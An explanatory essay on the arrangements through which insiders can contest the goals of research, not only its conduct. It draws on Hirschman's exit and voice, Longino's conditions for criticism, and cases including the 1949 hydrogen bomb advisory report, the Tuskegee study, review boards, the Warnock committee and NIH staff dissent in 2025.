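# How Researchers Can Challenge the Purpose of AI Research from Within

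## What it means to challenge the purpose of research

People who work in a field sometimes object to what its research is for. A physicist may think a certain weapon should never exist, a biologist may think nobody should make a certain organism, and an engineer at an AI company may think the whole industry has the wrong goal. Such an objection is a purpose challenge, which disputes the goal of a line of research. A conduct challenge accepts the goal but disputes how people pursue it, for example because somebody skipped a test, hid a result or failed to ask for a patient's consent. Universities, hospitals, agencies and companies have rules and offices for conduct challenges, and considerable experience using them. The arrangements for purpose challenges are less consistent. Some are official, such as advisory committees and published dissents, while critics have had to improvise others.

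The same worry can lead someone to challenge either the conduct or the purpose of research. Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable AI models) fears that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Company policy requires a test for that danger before release, but the engineer discovers that the team skipped it to meet a deadline. An objection to skipping the test is a conduct challenge, and the obvious remedy is to run the test.

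Suppose the team did run the test, the model passed, and the engineer still thinks the company should not release it. Whether this objection is about conduct or purpose depends on the engineer's reason. If the engineer thinks the test is too weak to support the company's own safety promises, the objection is still about conduct. If the engineer thinks no test result could justify giving such a tool to strangers, the objection is about the model's purpose. The engineer may go further and hold that nobody should build systems of this kind at all. Whether the team ran the test then hardly matters, and a flawless result might even make things worse by removing an obstacle to release.

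Most complaint systems can handle only the skipped test. A complaints office compares what somebody did with a rule, and a skipped test involves a rule, a date, a responsible person and a remedy. The office can assess an objection to the release only if the company has a written standard for releases. It has no rule for assessing an objection to the whole kind of system, because the rules serve the goal of building it. The office also tends to report to the people who chose that goal, so even a sympathetic investigator could do little more than pass the objection upward.

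There is a decent case for this narrowness. An organisation that reopened its mission at every complaint would get little done. In a public agency, elected officials often set the goal, and staff should not overrule them. But the narrowness also gives a critic who objects to the whole enterprise a strong reason to complain about skipped tests instead, since those complaints get a hearing. The company then runs the missing test and carries on, and the complaints office can count the case as resolved without anyone having addressed the critic's main objection.

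Other mechanisms go further. A hotline takes reports of misconduct, often anonymous, and passes them to investigators. A dissent channel is an official procedure for sending disagreement to people who must read or answer it. An ombuds office hears complaints in confidence and helps resolve them as a neutral party, but cannot decide policy. An advisory commission studies a question and makes a recommendation, which the body that appointed it may ignore. Members who disagree with the majority may write a minority report, which appears with the majority's decision. The remaining mechanisms act on the work itself. A right of refusal lets a person decline particular work without losing the job, though somebody else will usually do it instead. A moratorium temporarily halts a kind of research, by agreement or by order, and a veto lets a person or body stop a project outright.

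### Leaving, speaking and getting an answer

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert O. Hirschman introduced the usual terms for what dissatisfied members of an organisation can do. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and agitate for change, which he called voice. He argued that exit often weakens voice without reversing the decline that led people to leave, and that loyalty matters because it slows departures and gives voice time to work.

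Exit also sends a less clear message than voice, as the journalist Roger Lowenstein (2025) illustrates with a restaurant. A diner who tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked has made the complaint clear and can repeat it. If the diner simply stops coming, the reason may be the hamburger or something else, and the diner has given up the chance to complain later. A researcher who quietly resigns leaves the employer similarly unsure of the reason. But voice takes time, effort and perhaps money, as Hirschman noted in a later article, and employees who speak up can also lose their jobs.

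Loyalty can give people a reason to stay and fix a good project that they think colleagues are botching. It gives them much less reason to stay if they think the project itself is wrong, and their work supports the project for as long as they do. The people with the strongest objections to a goal are therefore probably the most likely to leave or never join, so an organisation can have little internal dissent about its purpose even if it has never silenced anyone.

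The philosopher of science Helen Longino is more useful on whether anybody listens to those who stay. She asked what a scientific community must do for criticism to improve its beliefs. Rolin (2021) lists the four conditions from Longino's book *The Fate of Knowledge*: publicly recognised venues, uptake of criticism, shared standards, and tempered equality of intellectual authority. Lee and Schunn explain that venues are places, such as journals and conferences, where people can re-examine evidence and background assumptions. Uptake means that the community responds to criticism with new data, reasons or arguments, and sometimes changes its mind. Shared standards are the public criteria that critics and those they criticise both use to judge a theory. Tempered equality bases a person's authority on intellectual capacity and education rather than rank.

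This last condition is harder to apply to goals than to theories. Physicists who disagree about a measurement know roughly what would settle it, but they may agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to build a weapon. A channel open only to critics who accept the organisation's standards would shut out those who think the standards are mistaken. Philosophers dispute the condition even for ordinary scientific dissent. *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?* (Intemann and de Melo-Martín, 2014) examines the two usual requirements for a hearing, that dissenters take up criticism of their own views and that they share some standards for appraising theories, and concludes that neither succeeds.

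With that condition set aside, the two bodies of work yield six tests for any arrangement through which critics might challenge a goal.

1. Scope: may the critic contest the goal, or only the conduct? Longino's venues are of no use to a critic whose subject they exclude.
2. Standing: who may speak? This is tempered equality put as a practical question, and it covers junior staff, outsiders and people whom the research may harm.
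3. Protection: what does speaking cost, and who bears the cost? If voice is dearer than exit, people will leave.
4. Duty to reply: must somebody answer, with reasons? Without this there is a venue and no uptake.
5. Power to change the decision: can the challenge alter what happens, through a vote, a veto or a decision-maker who is really still undecided? Otherwise voice is a ritual that people perform before leaving.
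6. Public record of use: can outsiders learn that somebody used the arrangement, and what came of it? Without a record, the silence of contented staff and the silence of frightened staff look the same.

The tests do not add up to a single score because an ombuds office, for example, can offer excellent protection but, by design, have no power over policy.

### Dissent that does damage

A channel that must hear everybody can also do harm. *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) argues that some dissent impedes the growth of knowledge in two ways. Scientists may have to answer a seemingly endless series of unhelpful objections, and they may become afraid to take up certain topics or to defend their conclusions as firmly as they think right. The paper's main case is the climate scientist Michael Mann, whose "hockey stick" graph shows the sharp warming of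 the late twentieth century. In 2005 a US congressman, Joe Barton, took up a flawed critique of the graph and demanded Mann's computer code and details of his funding sources and research history. Barton had no authority to compel an answer, but Mann still lost working time to the demand and had to take legal advice.

Biddle and Leuschner argue that dissent from a hypothesis is damaging when four conditions hold together. First, wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science. Second, the dissenting research violates established standards. Third, it accepts risks to the public in order to avoid risks to producers. Fourth, those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people. Dissent can also be damaging without meeting all four conditions, and the damage depends on how a society spreads and uses bad research. Someone who denies Einstein's relativity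 of simultaneity on poor grounds does not harm physics, because no powerful interest gains from the denial.

In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2014) called targeting dissent as an obstacle to public policy "misguided and dangerous." Nash replied, in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science*, that leaving dissent alone can also be dangerous and that targeting it is sometimes the best option available.

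Little of this applies directly to challenges to purpose. "This should not be built" is not a hypothesis, so it breaks no standard of research merely by contradicting the consensus. Those who say it usually want the producer to give something up so that the public can avoid a risk, which is the reverse of the third condition. The concern about time does carry over, because an unlimited duty to reply would let any persistent objector occupy the staff indefinitely. The sensible remedy is to limit the duty to reply without narrowing what people may challenge. Each distinct argument should get one reasoned answer, and the matter should be reopened when somebody brings something new. A person outside the contested project should judge what counts as new, or the limit becomes a way to silence the critic. The channel should not screen people by motive, which Biddle and Leuschner themselves rejected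 as a practical test because it is hard to establish and because impure motives can serve science well.

*On epistemically detrimental dissent*, which builds critically on their account, is in some tension with the sixth test. It traces the harm to skewed science combined with effective public dissemination. On that view, an objection that stays inside an organisation is nearly harmless, but a public record brings back some of the risk. A public record that includes both the arguments and the replies seems safer than secrecy or a record of the objections alone.

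### The hydrogen bomb report of October 1949

The tests describe an arrangement, so the results of using it need separate terms. Four outcomes cover most cases, and a case can have more than one. The goal changed if the organisation dropped, halted or redirected the research. The conduct changed if the goal stayed the same but the work became slower, narrower or more careful. Nothing changed if the research went on as before. The critic was removed if they lost a job, a post or necessary access, whatever reason the organisation gave. A voluntary resignation counts as exit, not removal. A change that follows a challenge was not necessarily caused by it.

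The best-documented challenge to the purpose of research in the early nuclear age shows how the tests work. After the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez campaigned for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of US nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, chaired this panel of scientists and engineers. Eight of its nine members met in Washington at the end of October.

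The General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years at better than even, but no member would endorse a high-priority programme. Some of their objections were technical. Only a full test could show whether a design worked, and the bomb might cost more than ordinary atomic bombs for the same area of damage. But they objected mainly to the goal. Six members, including Oppenheimer, signed a majority annex that warned of "a weapon of genocide" and declared: "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi used fiercer language in a minority annex, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their recommendation was softer. They proposed inviting other nations to pledge not to build it, which would make American restraint depend on the Soviet response. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein,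 1989) points out that this implied America would need the bomb if the Soviets built it, and that neither group explained why that should or should not be so.

The arrangement did well on scope, partly because the members answered a broader question than the Commission had asked. Most of the Commission's questions concerned cost and military worth, such as whether a Super would be worth "2, 5, 50 existing weapons". Nobody ruled the members' broader answer out of scope. The commissioners then did the same in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to President Harry Truman, where they wrote that their role should go beyond that of experts on cost and feasibility. Three of the five recommended against development "at this time".

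Few people had a formal say in the debate, and this shut out supporters of the bomb as well as opponents. The public did not know about the debate. Alvarez, who wanted the bomb, was not invited to the meeting and stood at the entrance of the building to watch people come and go. Supporters without a seat lobbied senators and commissioners instead. Rabi later complained that they had defied the rules, though Galison and Bernstein note in their defence that, unlike Oppenheimer, these scientists had no formal route to power.

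No one was required to answer the committee, but it received serious replies. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did equal damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that war itself was immoral and that ranking weapons by immorality was folly. Lee DuBridge, a member of the committee's majority, answered this kind of argument by saying that one need not call the atomic bomb moral to think that a great step further would make the country's position worse. But McMahon and the Chiefs were trying to persuade Truman, not the committee. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state and the adviser Truman trusted most on the question, had heard Oppenheimer out in private and could not see how to persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. The majority annex offered little against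 this central objection beyond the claim that existing atomic bombs were enough for retaliation.

The committee could only try to persuade. On 31 January 1950, Acheson and the secretary of defense recommended going ahead, as did David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, reluctantly. Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting. Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, announced that the Commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including this one. He also ordered a review of the country's objectives in peace and war, which became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. The government therefore officially examined the wider question of purpose after it had decided to proceed.

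The committee had asked the government to declassify enough for an open statement of policy. Truman barred officials and scientific advisers from speaking publicly in November. On the day of the decision, he told Lilienthal to release no further official information without approval (Truman, 1950). The committee's report stayed secret until 1974. Many opponents of the bomb believed that secrecy had defeated them. The polling that Galison and Bernstein cite only partly supports this view. Americans favoured building the bomb by 73 per cent to 18, but about half would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. An open debate would probably not have won support for the unconditional renunciation that the committee's majority wanted, but it might have helped Fermi and Rabi's proposal. After the report became public, the physicist Herbert York judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen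 Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct.

The first outcome was that nothing changed. When Lilienthal brought the news, some members asked whether they should resign, and he urged them to stay. This is an example of what Hirschman calls loyalty.

The other outcome, which bears on protecting researchers who object, came in 1954, when the Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which the report served as evidence. His secretary had predicted, on seeing the report, that it would get him into a lot of trouble. Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* records that, under questioning, Oppenheimer conceded that the majority annex had opposed the programme itself and not only a crash programme, but also said the members had told the Commission their opposition could not be permanent and unqualified.

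It is harder to say how far the dissent caused the removal. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2022), in *Oppenheimer*, calls the affair "pure political character assassination", but also thinks that the Commission would probably have revoked the clearance under a fair procedure, because Oppenheimer had lied to security officers. The Department of Energy vacated the decision in December 2022 on the ground that the Commission had broken its own rules, which left the question of motive mostly unresolved. In any case, the challenge was over by the time of the hearing, since Oppenheimer had supported building hydrogen bombs since 1951.

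## Medicine: complaints, ethics boards and the right to refuse

The government had asked Oppenheimer's committee for its opinion, but the two men who objected to the Tuskegee syphilis study in the 1960s did so unasked. The US Public Health Service began the study in 1932 in Macon County, Alabama, to learn the effects of untreated syphilis. The historian Allan Brandt recounts that it followed 400 Black men with the disease and 200 without it, and that researchers published papers on them every four to six years. Penicillin had become the preferred treatment by the early 1950s, but the men did not receive it, and the Service tried several times to prevent them from getting treatment.

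Most abuses in research can be corrected without ending the research, for example with a better consent form or a safer dose. But the Tuskegee study was designed to observe untreated syphilis. Anyone who wanted the men treated was asking for the study to end, so even a narrow medical complaint about the lack of treatment challenged the study's purpose.

### Seven years of complaints about Tuskegee

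Irwin Schatz, a young cardiologist in Detroit, came across the study's thirty-year report while glancing through a medical journal one evening, as he later told Civil Beat (2013). He wrote to Donald Rockwell, a co-author of the report, in a letter that the National Library of Medicine dates to 11 June 1965. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences reprinted part of it in a tribute after his death, UAMS (2015). Schatz assumed that the researchers thought their information was worth the men's sacrifice, and said that in that case they should "re-evaluate their moral judgments". The letter went to another co-author, Anne Yobs of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the part of the Service that by then ran the study. She told her superiors that it was the first letter of its kind and that she did not plan to answer it. Schatz never got a reply. His letter stayed in the files until the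 *Wall Street Journal* obtained it through a records request in 1972.

Peter Buxtun had better standing, since he worked for the Service in San Francisco, tracing cases of venereal disease. He wrote to CDC officials in 1966. They summoned him to Atlanta in 1967 and berated him for impertinence, according to an obituary carried by Alabama Public Radio (2024). He left for law school but wrote again in November 1968, this time pointing out that all the men in the study were Black.

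In February 1969 the CDC convened a panel of five outside experts to decide whether the study should go on, with the power to end it. One member, the physician Gene Stollerman, argued for treating the men. The others thought that treatment so late in the disease might do them more harm than good, and the panel agreed that the study should continue until the last man had died and doctors had examined his body. The panel had no Black members, and nobody consulted the men. One panellist worked for the foundation that had helped to pay for the autopsies. The arrangement passes on scope and power to change the decision, but it failed on standing, and that failure left the men without treatment for almost four more years.

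In 1972 Buxtun gave his documents to Edith Lederer, a reporter he knew at the Associated Press, who passed them to her colleague Jean Heller. Heller's story appeared on 25 July. Thirty days later the health department announced a panel under Broadus Butler, the president of Dillard University, and asked it whether the study was justified and whether it should continue, as SNAC's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel* records. The panel advised stopping the study in October, and the department ended it in November. More than seven years of internal complaints had failed to stop the study, which ended less than four months after Heller's story appeared.

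The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973) judged that the study had been unjustified from the start. One member, the Yale psychiatrist and law professor Jay Katz, added a separate statement, *Reservations About the Panel Report on Charge I*. He argued that the fundamental wrong was that the men were "never fairly consulted about the research project", rather than that they went untreated, since some might have declined treatment. This criticism is strong because it applies even to 1932, when the available treatments were poor. It also turns an objection to the study's goal into a question about consent, which a committee can check in advance. American medicine built its system of review largely on such questions.

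### Beecher's twenty-two examples

Another critic, the Harvard anaesthesia professor Henry Beecher, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in June 1966. It described 22 studies, most of them already published, by respectable investigators. In one, doctors gave placebos to servicemen with streptococcal infections, although penicillin was known to prevent the rheumatic fever that can follow. In another, doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients and told them only that they would receive "some cells".

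Beecher left out the names of the investigators and their hospitals, along with the references that would have identified them, because he wanted to show that the problem was general. Despite his seniority, another leading journal had turned down an earlier version, and colleagues had attacked him over a lecture on the same theme. But he kept his professorship, and nobody could file his article away as Yobs had filed Schatz's letter.

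The article's effects are harder to establish. In February 1966, the Public Health Service had already begun to require committee review of research on people before funding it at outside institutions. Katz noted that the Service's own study in Alabama went without such review that year. Publication also did not stop every study on Beecher's list. Researchers at the Willowbrook State School in New York, who deliberately infected children with hepatitis, continued for several more years. The article probably did more to prepare opinion for regulation. When Katz, Brown and colleagues reviewed federal policy for the Tuskegee panel, they wrote that their concern should surprise nobody, citing the public debate over the cancer-cell injections.

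Beecher had little trust in committees and thought the best safeguard was a conscientious investigator. He accepted the goals of clinical research and thought American medicine was basically sound, so his challenge was to the conduct of research, though it was unusually broad.

### What a review board can stop

Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, and federal rules now require most government-funded research on people to get approval from an institutional review board. The board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution.

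1. The investigator submits the study plan, the consent form and the recruitment materials.
2. The institution decides whether the study is exempt. A single experienced reviewer may approve certain low-risk studies but cannot reject one.
3. Other studies go to a meeting, where a majority of members must be present, including a non-scientist. A member with a conflicting interest may supply information but not vote.
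4. The members check the study against a list of criteria. Among other things, the plan must keep risks as low as it reasonably can, choose subjects fairly, obtain informed consent and protect privacy. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge.
5. A majority of those present approves the study, requires changes or rejects it. The board must give the investigator written reasons for a rejection and a chance to respond.
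6. The board reviews riskier studies at least once a year and can suspend or end one that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm.

University officials may block a study the board has approved, but they may not overrule a rejection. Few bodies in science have this much power over other people's research, and the Tuskegee study could hardly pass step 4 today. The investigator has a right to the board's reasons. A technician or a member of the public who thinks the study should not happen can write to the board, but no rule obliges it to consider their argument. The board must record votes and disputes in its minutes, but it need not publish the minutes.

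The main restriction is on which risks a board should consider. Under the federal rule 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as risks within its responsibility.

Suppose a laboratory wants to test a drug that keeps soldiers awake for three days. The board must ask what the drug may do to the volunteers' hearts. It is not allowed to count it against the study that armies might force the drug on conscripts, or that employers might come to expect night-shift workers to take it. A member who thinks nobody should develop such a drug has grounds to vote no only if the protocol has some other fault, and so, like the engineer with the skipped test, has a reason to look for one.

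The rule leaves a little room for arguments about purpose. Boards weigh the importance of the expected knowledge, so a member can argue that a pointless study does not justify even a small risk. But the weighing is lopsided, because boards count the value of the knowledge but not the harm from using it.

The restriction has a good defence. Almost any finding about crime, sex, race or drugs might affect policy, so a board that could reject studies on that ground could keep whole subjects out of a university because its members disliked the likely answers. Academic freedom would then depend on the politics of the local board. Board members, who might be a surgeon, a statistician and a retired teacher, can judge whether a consent form is clear, but they also have no special ability to forecast what armies will do with a drug in twenty years, and the board at the next university might forecast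 the opposite.

Some effects, however, are near-term and foreseeable. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai tribe, who understood that it would be used to study diabetes. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and some members objected that the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its own origins. The university settled with the tribe in 2010. Better consent would have addressed part of the complaint, but a finding can harm a group even if every donor properly consented. The competence argument shows that a local board is the wrong body to judge a line of research, but someone else might still need to judge it. Outside a few fields, nobody has both that job and the power to refuse. Bioethics commissions can discuss such questions, but they only advise.

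On balance, the limit seems right for local boards. It becomes a problem when an institution treats the board's approval as an answer to people who asked whether the research should be done at all.

### Stopping a trial that has begun

Many large trials also have a data monitoring board, a small group of outside clinicians and statisticians who examine the results as they accumulate. Patients and investigators usually do not know who is receiving which treatment. At planned intervals, a statistician separate from the trial team compares the treatment groups, and the board studies the comparison in a closed session.

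The board cannot stop the trial just because it sees a striking difference, because testing the data repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If a treatment has no effect and the board tests the data five times at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 14 per cent. The trial's statisticians therefore set stricter thresholds in advance. Under the common O'Brien–Fleming method, with five evenly spaced tests, the difference must exceed about 4.6 standard errors at the first test but only about 2.0 at the last. Boards often act on weaker evidence when the difference suggests harm.

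After each review, the board recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. It may advise stopping because the treatment clearly works, because it does harm, or because the trial is unlikely to answer its question. The sponsor formally makes the decision, but would need a very good reason to overrule a safety warning. In May 2002 the monitoring board of the Women's Health Initiative advised ending a trial in which 16,608 women took either combined hormones or a placebo. Breast cancers had crossed the threshold, and the overall harms exceeded the benefits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency paying for the trial, stopped it that July, about three years early.

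A monitoring board can end a very expensive project within weeks, which no critic at Tuskegee could do. But it acts on evidence about the patients in the trial and on relevant results from elsewhere. Such a board might well have ended the Tuskegee study when penicillin became available, without having to decide whether the study should have begun.

### Refusing to take part

Someone who cannot stop a project may still be able to refuse to work on it. The Church Amendments, named after Senator Frank Church, date from 1973, the year the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide. They bar institutions that receive certain federal health funds from punishing staff who refuse, on religious or moral grounds, to assist with abortions or sterilisations. They also protect staff who have performed these procedures.

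Congress extended the protection to research in the same 1974 act that dealt with review boards. Nobody has to assist with research funded through a health department programme if it would violate their religious beliefs or moral convictions. This is broad enough that a laboratory technician can refuse to work on a project because they think it should not exist. Enforcement is weaker. A New York nurse, Catherina Cenzon-DeCarlo, sued a hospital that she said had forced her to assist with an abortion, and a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the law gave her no right to sue. She could complain to the department, which decides whether to act.

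Professional bans work differently, because they forbid even willing members to take part. The American Medical Association has held since 1980 that doctors should not participate in executions, and since 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology has been able to revoke the certificate of a member who does. A doctor under pressure from a prison can point to the ban, which is easier than defending a personal objection. States have still continued to execute prisoners, using other staff or willing doctors.

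Refusal can affect the goal of the work when the people refusing are hard to replace. In February 2006 a federal judge required California either to change its drugs or to have an anaesthesiologist present at the execution of Michael Morales. Two agreed to attend, then withdrew when they learned that they might have to intervene if he woke. California called off the execution and carried out none between then and 2019, when its governor declared a moratorium. The court order had made the doctors' skill indispensable, whereas the director of an ordinary laboratory can find another technician.

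### The Bethesda Declaration

These arrangements were of little use to NIH staff who objected to the direction of the whole agency in 2025. On 9 June they sent an open letter, 27 UNIHTED's *The Bethesda Declaration* (2025), to the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, and copied in the health secretary and members of Congress. It reported that since January NIH had cancelled 2,100 research grants worth about $9.5 billion. It asked Bhattacharya to restore grants delayed or ended for political reasons, let vetted foreign collaborations continue, restore independent peer review, keep paying research institutions' overheads at realistic rates instead of a flat 15 per cent, and reinstate essential staff.

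The signatories accepted the agency's official mission and accused its leaders of abandoning it. Some of their complaints were about conduct, such as halting trials in ways that left patients with unmonitored implants. But the dispute over whether NIH should study health disparities or the effects of climate change on health is about purpose, and the staff defended the old goals. Defenders of the long-range effects rule fear that officials will end research because they dislike its subject, and the signatories' account gives an example.

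Salon (2025) counted 92 named signatories on the first day and more than 250 anonymous ones. Others added their names later. *The Bethesda Declaration*, the organisers' report a year later (Adams, Anjos Breeden and colleagues), puts the totals at more than 600 NIH staff and 32,000 outside supporters. Jenna Norton, a lead organiser who oversaw research on health disparities, signed openly after wearing a mask to hide her identity at an earlier public forum (Fortune, 2025).

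The letter put Bhattacharya in an awkward position because he had promised to welcome dissent and the signatories had modelled it on the Great Barrington Declaration, his own 2020 protest against Covid lockdowns. According to Michigan Public (2025), he answered at once that the letter contained "some fundamental misconceptions", including about NIH's support for international work. On 21 July he met signatories at a roundtable. This was far more of a response than Schatz got, although Adams and colleagues say that Bhattacharya then largely ignored what they had told him. A department spokesperson told Government Executive that he remained open to talking with them directly (*A year after sounding the alarm, NIH dissenters say political influence is*, 2026).

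In November 2025 NIH put Norton on paid leave. The Declaration may not have been the only reason, because she had also criticised the administration during that autumn's government shutdown (Michigan Public, *She criticized President Trump during the shutdown*, 2025). House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2025) called the leave illegal retaliation. NIH ordered her back to work on 4 May 2026 without explanation, according to 27 UNIHTED's *NIH Vigils Newsletter 5/2/26* (2026). Her lawyers reported in Katz Banks Kumin's *One Year Later, Reinstated NIH Whistleblower Dr. Jenna Norton Is Still Waiting* (2026) that her complaint was still pending in mid-November at the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that investigates reprisals against whistleblowers. Adams and colleagues add that superiors censured other signatories and that outside groups targeted some with records requests.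 Of the 74 current and former staff who published the anniversary report in June 2026, 35 still withheld their names.

The demands have fared unevenly, and the improvements came mostly from courts and Congress:

- **Grants.** A week after the Declaration, a federal judge ruled the terminations illegal and ordered NIH to restore some of the money, as Waldman (2025), in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*, reported. The Supreme Court suspended that part of the order in August. By June 2026 NIH had reinstated thousands of grants, often under court order, but more than 1,000 remained cancelled, according to Government Executive. Researchers filed a proposed class action that September (ACLU's *Complaint* (2026)).
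- **Foreign partners.** NIH made an exception for studies with human participants in July 2025 and later created a new kind of grant, whose first awards Adams and colleagues do not expect before spring 2027.
- **Peer review.** In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed that political appointees approve awards. The administration had backed down for the time being by September, according to Abramsky (2026), in *Don’t Be Fooled*. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reported that the block on the rule depended on a stopgap spending law.
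- **Overheads.** A federal court had blocked the 15 per cent cap in April 2025, two months before the Declaration.
- **Staff.** NIH had lost more than 4,400 people, about a fifth of its workforce, by June 2026.

The Declaration may have helped by giving judges, legislators and reporters an inside account, but the lawsuits over grants and overheads were already under way when it appeared. The staff later proposed a formal way to dissent, which suggests they had lacked one. Adams and colleagues want NIH to let its experts file dissenting opinions whenever leaders cancel a grant or alter one for political reasons, so that there is a record of who decided and who disagreed.

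## Bioethics: critics appointed and paid by the field

Review boards are not allowed to weigh the long-range effects of knowledge, so somebody else has to. Since the 1980s governments have given much of this work to ethicists, lawyers and social scientists, either by paying them from a research budget or by appointing them to advisory bodies. Both arrangements give critics time, information and an audience, but they let the people who run the research, or their political superiors, choose the critics and the questions they address.

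### The genome project's ethics money

In October 1988 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, launched the NIH's part of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA. Asked about ethics at a press conference, he set aside 3 to 5 per cent of the budget to study the project's ethical, legal and social implications. Eric Juengst ran the resulting programme, known as ELSI, at the NIH from 1990 to 1994. In *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996), he recalls that Watson's decision surprised Congress as much as it did biologists.

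The programme's share reached 5 per cent in 1991, and two years later Congress made 5 per cent the legal minimum. By the end of fiscal year 1999, the NIH had spent more than $58 million on the programme, and its partner, the Department of Energy, had spent another $18.2 million, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). In 2021 the programme received $23 million of the genome institute's $437 million budget for outside research.

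Most of the money went to academics through competitive grants. They studied how people reacted to genetic tests, drafted a model privacy law and wrote about the history of eugenics. Some of this work affected policy. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law at first held that the Americans with Disabilities Act did not cover tests for future disease, but reversed its position after about three years of argument with the programme's advisers and grantees. Dolan and colleagues also credit the field with influencing the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008.

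These studies dealt with the use of genetic knowledge once people had it, but some biologists doubted that the project should happen at all. Bernard Davis, in *Yes*, an article for *The Scientist*, complained that more than 95 per cent of the genome did not seem interesting enough to explore in detail. Juengst concedes that the ethics programme's design "effectively forecloses" any programme-funded discussion of whether the project was a better use of public money than the alternatives. When an early workshop ranked the policy questions, it did not rank whether the project should go ahead. Two grantees, George Annas and Sherman Elias, thought this proper, since a project is a poor judge of its own priority. They were probably right, but no other body had comparable money to study the question.

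Watson may have wanted it that way. Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the programme's working group, reported that he said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked". Watson liked to provoke people, and his motives do not show what his grantees were free to write.

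Juengst's defence is that the grantees were very free. Outside reviewers judged their proposals, and they could publish whatever they found. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner began by studying whether the project would harm small laboratories and later wrote about how its leaders set priorities. Dorothy Nelkin, also a sociologist, analysed the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote their work. A geneticist called the project the only federal science programme he had seen that "feeds the dogs that bite it". Juengst even thought that enough critical grantees might persuade Congress to stop funding the project. That never happened, and none of his examples shows a grantee arguing that the project should end, but they do show that the money could support criticism of the project's assumptions and habits.

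The working group had less freedom than the grantees. This committee of outside experts steered the grants and made its own policy proposals, including one for universal health coverage. One genome scientist complained, "Let Hillary pay for it." Early in 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned as chair in February, accusing the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and statements. She also thought Collins had begun to stack the group by adding a genome scientist without its vote. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had limits because it was not a free-standing commission. Troy Duster, a sociologist who replaced Andrews for a time, asked why the money should be split 95 to 5 rather than 50 to 50.

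Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then commissioned an evaluation. In December 1996 the evaluators found the group's mandate "too broad to be satisfied by any single body" and proposed dividing it. The remaining members resigned. Later advisory groups mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities. Policy questions went to other committees, few of which Dolan and colleagues consider truly independent of the NIH. The evaluators had a point, since a research centre is an odd place to make national health policy. But within a year of a public quarrel, the reorganisation also removed the only body in the programme that could collectively disagree with its funder.

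Another review, in 2000, found very few legal, philosophical or economic analyses among the grants, and a lack of work on the broader implications of genetic knowledge. Dolan and colleagues suspect that a new review might find further gaps, especially in work critical of genome science. Some of these researchers work at a centre the programme funds, so their paper is modest evidence that grantees can criticise the programme. They would prefer agencies outside the NIH to make national science policy.

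### The Warnock committee

In 1982, four years after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born, the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on fertility treatment and embryo research. The health department proposed the members and let her object. Graham (2021) recounts in *Infertility* that she rejected a Catholic psychiatrist because he gave her "the creeps". One of the two doctors who took his place, the Catholic neurologist John Marshall, became one of the committee's leading opponents of embryo research.

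Members of the public who wrote to the committee were mostly hostile. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, found a tally in the committee's files of 284 letters against experiments on embryos and only eight in support of IVF. The members spent all of 9 November 1983 discussing embryo research. The questions in their briefing papers were whether to allow it at all and, if so, whether to stop it when the embryo begins to implant in the womb (after five or six days), when it finishes implanting (eleven or twelve days), or at fourteen days.

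Anne McLaren, the committee's senior biologist, gave the other members a reason to choose fourteen days. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks where the body will form, appears at about that point. Before then, the embryo has no nervous system and can still split into twins. The committee settled on fourteen days in December.

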